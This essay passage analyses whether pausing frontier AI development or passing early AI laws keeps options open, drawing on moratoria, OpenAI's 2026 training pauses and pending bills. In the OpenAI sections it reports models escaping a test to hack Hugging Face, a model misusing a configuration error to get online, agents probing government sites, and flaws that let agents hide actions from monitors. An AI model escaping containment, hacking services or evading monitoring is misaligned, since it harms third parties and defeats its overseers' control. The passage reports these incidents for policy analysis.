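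Bracketing wouldn't justify the fund, because she would be setting aside most of the good the fund is meant to do. It would be much more useful to a council deciding whether to drain a marsh. The council can estimate the effects on floods, rents and carbon over the next few decades, and if those estimates favour waiting, it has a reason to wait even though it doesn't know what the effects will be in the year 3000.

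DiGiovanni doubts that there is a single correct way to divide up the effects. The woman could say that she is confident about the children and clueless about the rest, which favours bednets. But she could also say that bednets slightly raise the risk of extinction in one possible world, making an enormous, happy future slightly less likely, and that she is clueless about everything else. That description counts against bednets.

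One answer starts from individual people, but this can be done in more than one way. Suppose that if the council waits, one bank of the river will escape a large flood and the other will suffer a small one, and nobody can say which bank is which. A farmer will also lose a little income. Villagers on either bank can't tell whether waiting is good for them, though it is clearly good for the villagers as a group. "Bottom-up" bracketing considers each person separately, so only the farmer's loss counts and the council should drain the marsh. "Top-down" bracketing uses the largest group for which the answer is clear, so the council should wait. An essay in the competition defended the bottom-up version, on the grounds that reasons to help people come from individuals. According to Aldred, the judge who liked it most for its method still doubted that either version would give much guidance, because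 a donation seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

### Successors who choose badly

Even if the woman could foresee every side effect of her fund and found them harmless, she would still have to ask what her successors will do with the money. Tomasik thinks the biggest danger of leaving decisions to future people is that they may not care about the same things. They will probably be clever enough, but cleverness also helps people pursue terrible goals.

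*The Case for Strong Longtermism* considers the risk that a later government might spend a national fund poorly. It says the country could write the fund's purpose into its constitution, and compound returns would make up for the remaining risk. Suppose the fund grows by 5% a year, and each year there is a 2% chance that someone with bad aims takes permanent control. After 50 years it will be about 11.5 times its original size, with a 36% chance of still being in good hands. If the people who take it over simply waste it, the fund is worth about 4.2 times its starting value, on average. But if each dollar they spend does as much harm as a dollar in good hands does good, the average is about minus 3.1 times the starting value. Compound returns don't make up for this harm, because it grows at the same rate as the fund.

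A larger fund may also be more tempting to seize. *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations* lists two unanswered questions about this risk, which are how often governments or others expropriate long-term investments and whether larger investments are more likely to be expropriated.

The same objection applies to the largest option, humanity's survival. People sometimes argue for preventing extinction on the grounds that survivors can still decide what kind of future is worth having, an argument Brauner and Grosse-Holz have examined. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and the people in charge could stop a bad one and raise its value to 0. If they always did so, being able to stop would add 5 on average. But a future might be bad because the people in charge don't care about those who suffer in it. They would then never use the option, so it would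 add nothing.

Unlike DiGiovanni's objection, this one can be tested against evidence. Vinding cites long-running studies in which people's core values stayed fairly stable through adulthood and concern for others tended to increase with age. These findings should reassure someone who plans to spend her savings herself in ten years, but they provide little evidence about a fund that strangers will control in a hundred years.

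## Does pausing frontier AI development preserve options or close them?

People who want to pause AI development hope to leave a hard decision to people who will know more. How many options a pause preserves depends on who stops and who can start again. One company can stop training its frontier models (the most capable ones) and resume whenever it likes. Several companies or governments can agree to slow down together. Or governments can ban large training runs everywhere and punish anyone who starts one. People call all three a "pause", although "pacing" is a more accurate word for an agreement to slow down, since nobody stops.

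People also tend to confuse the ability to pause with the decision to pause. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to stop. It says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this ability "capability restraint" and treats it as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with progress in safety research and the ability to tell how risky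 a system is.

Someone who thinks a pause today would be a mistake can still want the tools, because they would keep the option open. Building them doesn't stop any research, so most objections to pausing don't apply. But a system that shows governments who is training which models might also help them do other things. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed with the warning that "a bad implementation can make things worse". The signatories also say that the world doesn't have these tools yet, so an international pause now would have to rely on promises or on laws that are hard to check.

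### Starting again and regaining control

Developers who stop training new models this year can start again next year if they regret it, probably with better chips, but if they carry on and lose control of a system much cleverer than they are, they may not get another chance. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026), a plea to everyone building frontier AI, warns that "if we lose control, we may never recover it". The same asymmetry gave the director of the Roman dig a good reason not to dig faster.

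Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also suspects that the worriers assume later generations will be much less able to act than people are now, which would justify huge sacrifices to keep the decision with people alive today. Grace wrote these points quickly, and says the opposing view on this one seems so strange that she may be missing something. She may be missing that later generations might want to restart but be unable to, because a treaty forbids it and some of its members refuse to change it.

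Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs at a conference in New York in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules but now wants "a more blunt intervention" because companies blocked those rules for years. The pause would not cover narrow systems such as voice models or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more reliable and secure, and could help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

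These exceptions would make it easier to start again, because companies would keep their income and with it many of their engineers and data centres. But "indefinite" means only that nobody has set an end date, which leaves open what would have to happen before training could resume.

In the marsh calculations, waiting was worthwhile only if the council would learn something. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have learned little from one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so slowing down to study their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before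 models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

That supports slowing down now, but it also suggests a limit on what a long halt could achieve. If researchers learn mainly by studying new models, they will learn less once nobody trains any. They can still learn plenty from existing models, but they can't observe dangerous abilities that no model has yet.

People may be able to recover from a loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.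 People have recovered from the escapes so far, and the case for a pause depends on expecting that they won't recover from a later one, which nobody can test safely.

### How a pause could close options

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause now would probably mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence, and considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction. On this account, AI progress depends on Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and on growing investment. Investment depends in turn on momentum, interest rates and the mood of the market. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave and it would be hard to bring them back.

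This might well delay AI for a long time, but it gives less reason to think the delay would be permanent. If chips kept improving, training a given model would get cheaper each year, and the project would need fewer investors. A permanent halt would require something else to stop people, such as a law or a change in what they wanted.

The objection that a pause would be followed by a bigger jump assumes the opposite, that people keep buying chips during the pause. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year, and developers normally train one large model a year. If they skip two years, the next model will use eight times as much computing power as the last one, instead of twice as much. Researchers will also have missed the two models in between, in which they might have noticed a problem while it was still easy to fix.

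The two objections are unlikely to both hold at full strength. If investors leave, few chips will pile up, and if chips do pile up, somebody has been paying for them and will be eager to use them. Under Hendrycks's version of the pause, companies keep their customers, which makes a permanent halt less likely but a sudden jump more likely. Governments could prevent the jump by limiting the size of the first training runs after the pause, but they would then need an agreement on pacing as well as a ban.

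Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied to Hendrycks on the same panel that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This objection doesn't apply to a company that stops voluntarily, because nobody has to watch it. For an enforced ban, the amount of surveillance depends on what it takes to train a dangerous model. As long as that requires an enormous data centre, inspectors can look for large buildings and track chips. But if researchers find ways to do it with fewer chips, inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller sites.

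A ban that lasts for decades could therefore require much more surveillance than one that lasts a year. The surveillance powers might also outlast the ban, because governments would decide whether to give them up. In Pols and Romijn's terms, the change could be reversible for a government and irreversible for its citizens. Hodak's description seems exaggerated for a short ban on the largest training runs, but might become accurate if the ban lasted long enough.

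A pause could also lead to more deaths. About 62 million people die each year, based on the daily figure in Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. The paper's simplest calculation compares the roughly 40 years the average person has left with the roughly 1,400 they could expect if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those figures, launching superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people alive today, on average, unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone.

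That result compares launching superintelligence with *never* launching it, so it counts less against a pause than it seems to. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Even if superintelligence could have saved all of those people, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The first year of a pause might easily do that if researchers used it well, but the thirtieth probably wouldn't. Bostrom finds that on many assumptions the best plan is to reach the necessary level of capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His analysis therefore supports a short pause at the right moment but opposes an early one that nobody knows how to end.

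### What happened to earlier moratoria

People have halted other risky or harmful activities before, and what happened next gives some evidence about how often a halt becomes permanent.

| What stopped | Began | Ended | Cause | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA | July 1974 | February 1975 | Fear that altered bacteria would escape and infect people | The scientists taking part |
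| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | December 2017 | Accidents at government laboratories and worries about experiments with bird flu | The US government |
| EU approvals of genetically modified crops | October 1998 | May 2004 | Public distrust and demands for rules on labelling and tracing | The European Commission, if governments were deadlocked |
| Commercial whaling | Agreed in 1982, began in 1985–86 | Still in force | Whalers had depleted many whale populations | Three quarters of the votes in the International Whaling Commission |

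In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other researchers asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different sources), including some that would have put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Seven months later, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of this work could go ahead under safety rules, but they continued to put off a few of the most dangerous experiments. American officials issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience showed that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

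Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities. The American halt applied to federal funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and officials granted exemptions for some projects while it lasted. They ended it when they had a new system for reviewing proposals. But the researchers whose bird flu experiments had started the controversy didn't get approval to continue until about 2019, so their work stopped for longer than the official halt lasted. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending a new policy.

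Whether the European halt was reversible depends even more on which feature has to come back. The EU began approving genetically modified crops again after less than six years, starting with a sweetcorn for import as food. But European farmers still grow very few such crops, and the main one is a maize approved before the halt. The halt was therefore temporary for approvals, but much of it has continued in the fields.

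Whaling is the clearest example of a temporary ban that has lasted. When the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to pause commercial whaling, it also committed to assess whale populations by 1990 and consider setting new catch limits. Scientists later developed a cautious method for calculating those limits, but the members never agreed to use it for commercial hunting. The pause began because whales were scarce, and it has survived partly because many members now object to killing whales at all. Even so, Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume it as well.

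The whaling commission planned a review, but its moratorium is still in force, so a planned review is not enough to end a halt. The voting rule may matter more. In Europe, national governments couldn't agree on the sweetcorn, but the rules allowed the European Commission to approve it anyway. The whaling commission has no similar way to break a deadlock. Ending the moratorium takes three quarters of the votes, the same share that was needed to start it.

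Four cases can't establish much, and that explanation is only a guess made after looking at them. Even in a random sample, one moratorium out of four still in force would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80% (95% confidence interval). This sample isn't random, because these moratoria are famous, often for leading to well-known rules or long disputes. Lists like this one may also miss halts that became permanent if people started calling them bans. The cases do show that some halts become permanent and others don't.

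None of them is a close match for AI, either. Companies and investors would push hard for AI development to resume, probably much harder than anyone pushed for whaling to resume, since whaling was already in decline. That supports Grace's view. But modified crops were also profitable, and most of Europe did without them even though farmers elsewhere were growing them on a huge scale.

### OpenAI's two pauses

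OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's risk scale. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the halt covered only some aspects of training.

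The pause ended in stages. After two weeks, OpenAI went on with smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back some of the larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements.

By then OpenAI had also changed how it responded to alarms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity that caused it. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

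The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. The news came out on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* therefore presented the pause and the incidents together. But OpenAI later explained that the pause had started five days earlier, when monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access.

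Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. One exercise also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems. The eleven-day pause therefore gave OpenAI information as well as time, although some of that information came from running the models it was worried about.

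EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the new safeguards that OpenAI set out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and if one gets online anyway, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt the job. If that central system fails, the output of frontier research models also stops. A model has to pass a safety review before staff can use it outside the research environment, and another before its public release. OpenAI accepts that demanding stronger evidence slows releases.

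OpenAI reversed both pauses easily. It restarted within weeks and kept the new safeguards, which is some evidence against the claim that any halt would destroy the company's momentum. It isn't evidence about an international ban, because OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to restart.

That freedom is also the main weakness of a company's own pause. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but OpenAI itself judged whether that condition was met. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. AI agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

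Competition makes it harder for a company to wait alone. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive has discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

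### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei wants to slow progress but not halt it. In the September essay, he explains that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

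Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that Amodei believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic stopped believing that, he writes, it would stop. (The head of an AI company has obvious reasons to prefer this conclusion, though he is also proposing limits on his own business.)

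The essay outlines possible legislation, at a time when Congress is already considering several AI bills. One proposal would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to keep AI from designing its own successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself and has also delayed a pretraining run (the first stage of training a large model) by six weeks.

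Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time these measures would buy. In Lifland's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. Putting off one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. (Lifland thinks that last figure is slightly too low.)

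These middle estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a model of events that haven't happened. But unless they are far too low, the months that the waiting period would provide fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. He would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, which might close the gap but would also make the policy more like the pause he rejects.

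Lifland thinks a pause of even a year or two would be too short. If it takes many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, the United States can't wait that long alone, because its lead over China is much shorter. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

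Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar plan for a single company. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and define the pause in whatever way suited its teams. It would keep the staff it needed to restart by moving them to safety research and products, and it would resume training if other companies didn't follow. Irving thinks this would be difficult because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

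Both plans say what should happen if nobody else joins the pause, but countries that did join would need a rule for deciding when to speed up again. If they required a three-quarters majority, as the whaling commission does, a few impatient governments couldn't end the agreement early. But a little over a quarter of the members could keep it in force long after most researchers thought it was safe to resume development.

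## How hard is it to change early AI rules?

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring AI developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, without needing anyone's consent. But the same threshold later appeared in a California law from September 2025, in South Korean rules that took effect in January 2026, and in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July.

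Governments that regulate AI early usually expect to correct their rules as they learn more. How easily they can do so depends on what people have built around the rules by then.

### Why rules stick

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson uses an urn to show how early events can matter more than later ones. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn will end up mostly red about three times in four, whereas the hundredth draw changes the proportions by less than one percentage point.

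Pierson thinks that in politics, each step in one direction often makes the next step in that direction more attractive. Bad rules can also survive longer than bad products, since no competitor drives them out. Lawmakers often make laws hard to change so that their opponents can't undo them after the next election.

A rule is harder to change once companies have paid to comply with it. American power companies spent more than $18 billion on equipment to meet a 2012 limit on mercury and other toxic pollution. When the Trump administration reconsidered the legal basis for the limit in 2018, the utilities' trade association asked it to leave the limit in place. The utilities had already spent the money, and repeal might have made it harder to recover from customers.

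Other people may earn their living from a rule. A 2005 law requires American fuel companies to blend in renewable fuel, which has mostly meant ethanol made from maize. Ethanol plants now use more than a third of the country's maize, so farmers and their senators defend the requirement whatever researchers find about its effect on the climate. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would create a similar group for AI by requiring the largest developers to get assessments from licensed "independent verification organizations". These would have to be independent of the AI industry, but their business would come from the law.

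Agencies can outlast the problem they were meant to solve. The United States set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935, when most farms had no electricity. In 1949 the agency also started lending money for telephones. Nearly all farms had electricity by the mid-1950s, but a successor to the agency still exists today.

When other governments copy a rule, repealing the original achieves less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York revised its law to resemble California's. If California dropped its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, developers would still have to count operations for New York and South Korea.

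The last obstacle is the number of bodies that have to agree. Repealing a federal law takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. If each of the three were equally likely to agree or refuse, and decided independently, repeal would succeed one time in eight. Many bills don't get a vote. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that three more AI bills had no timetable for a Senate vote. Those bills would create rules, but a bill to repeal a rule has to go through the same steps.

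David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can control it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on it that control has become slow and expensive. Although people usually cite this as a reason to regulate early, early laws have the same problem, because legislators know least about which rules work when the rules are easiest to change. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, then actively looking for signs that they were wrong.

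### Having no rule can stick too

All this might seem to favour waiting. But companies also build on the absence of a rule, and then resist when someone proposes one.

In 1996, when few people used the internet, Congress protected online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Platforms then built services that publish billions of posts without checking them first, which would be very risky if they were liable for each one. Large technology companies defend the protection, as do many small websites and free-speech groups. No agency was created to administer it, but courts began reading it broadly in 1997, and lawyers have relied on their decisions ever since. The United States also put similar protection into trade agreements with Canada, Mexico and Japan, so Congress now has to consider those countries too when changing the law.

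In 2020, Trump and Biden both called for the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Yet Congress narrowed the law in an important way only once in the law's first 25 years, in 2018, to allow more lawsuits over sex trafficking.

The shield is itself a law, so it isn't a pure case of having no rule, but under it the ordinary liability for publishing something harmful mostly doesn't apply. Many people think it was a good idea and that the open internet depended on it. Whether or not they are right, legislators could have changed course much more easily in 1996 than they could today. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. A government that puts off regulating AI may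 likewise find it harder to change course later.

New AI laws could also protect some organisations from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. The verification rules in the July text of the FRONTIER Act don't give developers that protection, but they do protect verifiers. Nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, few organisations might agree to assess such models. But once verifiers and their insurers had set their prices expecting it to last, they would have a strong reason to fight its removal.

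### Europe and Colorado change their minds

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were meant to start in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The demanding rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were due in August 2026, with another year for AI built into products like medical devices.

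The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and many companies asked for a delay. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed one in a package called the "digital omnibus". In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The same deal added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

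In May 2024 Colorado's governor signed a law to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, though he said publicly that he had reservations about it. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature held a special session and delayed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027.

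These cases are evidence that the first rules legislators pass aren't necessarily permanent. Colorado's legislature undid most of its law within two years, needing only a special session and another bill. Even the EU, where many more people have to agree, changed its timetable in about six months.

These cases are much weaker evidence about rules already in force. Nearly all the changes affected duties that hadn't started yet, when companies had spent relatively little on compliance, no official had enforced anything, and few people could point to a benefit they would lose. The European bans and the duties for general-purpose models, which had started, stayed largely as they were. One exception was the Commission's proposal to soften a duty, in force since February 2025, for companies to make sure that their staff understand AI. Pierson's theory predicts this pattern, so the cases don't refute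 it. A harder test would be an attempt to remove the duties on general-purpose models after five years of enforcement.

Most of the pressure was also to loosen the rules. Companies that would have to comply were well organised and knew what the rules would cost them, while the people the rules might have protected often didn't know they would benefit. Europe and Colorado offer some comfort to anyone who worries that early AI laws will be too strict. The new European ban is a small sign that legislators can also tighten a law, but it dealt with an abuse that hardly anyone would defend in public.

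### A number that ages

Both the EU and California use training compute, the number of operations it takes to train a model, to decide which models need the most oversight. Developers can estimate it before they start training, and models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

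Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer operations, so a company might be able to train one of the world's most capable models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The company would still be a frontier developer under SB 53 if it had trained another model above that threshold. But the law's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model wouldn't cover the model below the threshold, however capable it was.

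Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027, and by 2028 it would be below the European threshold too. To keep covering models that capable, legislators would have to cut the threshold at the same rate. But they also have a reason to raise it, because as chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of any given size, including companies whose models are well behind the frontier and pose little danger.

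So it matters who can change the number, and in which direction.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can change it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission, unless the Parliament or national governments object within three months (or six, if they ask for longer) | Either |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The state legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Either |
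| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10²⁶ | A Commerce Department official | Up only |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10²⁶ | Congress, by passing another law | Either |

The FRONTIER Act requires the official to review the threshold at least every two years and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the official could only raise it. The official might conclude that dangerous models fall outside the law and have no power to include them. The restriction presumably reassures smaller developers that nobody can suddenly bring them under the law. But the bill already protects them by applying its main duties only to companies with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years.

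The European design looks better on this point. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and it can decide that a model below it poses systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. A mistake in the threshold therefore does less damage. But the Commission's power to change the threshold lasts for five years at a time and renews automatically only if neither the Parliament nor the governments object.

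California's arrangement depends on the legislature taking the department's advice. A review can easily lead to nothing, as it did with whaling.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that such laws deserve a presumption in their favour when a government is responding to a newly recognised risk. Legislators can act on what they know, see what happens, and decide again with better information.

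The main effect of a sunset clause is to reverse the default. Take the House, the Senate and the president again, each equally likely to favour or oppose a law. They would repeal a permanent law one time in eight, so it would survive seven times in eight, but they would renew a temporary law only one time in eight. Since their opinions are the same in both cases, the law's survival depends almost entirely on whether the original law included an expiry date.

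Real legislatures renew temporary laws much more often than that, partly because a deadline makes them bargain and partly because people who gain from a law lobby to keep it. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and kept the other two in force until 2020 through repeated extensions.

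Some temporary laws do end. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government, expired in 1801 as the party that had passed it left office. A ten-year federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004. These are famous cases, so they can't show how often temporary laws are renewed, but they do show that a sunset clause guarantees neither expiry nor renewal.

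A law can also expire for reasons unrelated to its merits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which makes it easier for companies to tell the government about cyberattacks, lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over the federal budget. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only until the end of January 2026.

A draft AI law from June 2026, known as the Great American AI Act, would have extended that act to 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also have *preempted*, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names the draft's sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

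The sunset clause in the draft Great American AI Act applied to a limit on state regulation. After three years the states would have regained their powers automatically, and companies that wanted to keep the limit would have had to persuade Congress to extend it. That is much easier to reverse than a permanent limit, or than the ten-year one the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop from a budget bill in July 2025. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework proposed up to then but thinks its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing. By the time the state laws came back, most of the models they were written for would be obsolete.

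### What Washington is considering

By December 2026 preemption had largely dropped out of the main proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations had asked the Senate for this kind of federal "floor". A floor makes it easier to correct a federal law that turns out to be too weak, because any state can add to it without waiting for Congress, but it doesn't help correct one that is too strict.

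The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the easiest arrangement to abandon. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company can leave at any time and a later president can ignore it.

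Even so, parts of the accord might last. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Once they have, some audit firms will want the work to continue, and some companies will want their rivals to bear the same expense. That could make it easier to turn the accord into law, which the White House was already considering when the companies signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

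The July text of the FRONTIER Act puts time limits on its strongest power. The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop training or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most and a final one after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after finding that the danger still existed, and would have to lift it early if the danger passed. These limits protect a company from an order that stays in place only because officials neglect to lift it. But an order might also lapse because officials were slow or distracted, and the resulting damage could be much harder to undo than a few more weeks of delay.

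The MONITOR Act reverses that default. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so if officials did nothing, the model would stay unreleased. Companies with approved models would have some reason to defend the system, since it would slow competitors still waiting for approval.

The SAFE AI Act would leave more of the detail to officials, who could set safety standards and require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. They could presumably revise those limits without a new law. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs calls the proposal "built to adapt as the technology changes". A later administration that wanted no limits could use the same flexibility. Trump needed only a signature to revoke Biden's order, and officials who can tighten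 a standard quickly can usually loosen it quickly too. Legislators could let officials tighten a standard alone but require a vote of Congress to loosen it. That would be the opposite of the July FRONTIER Act's rule on compute, and it would make a needlessly strict standard harder to fix.

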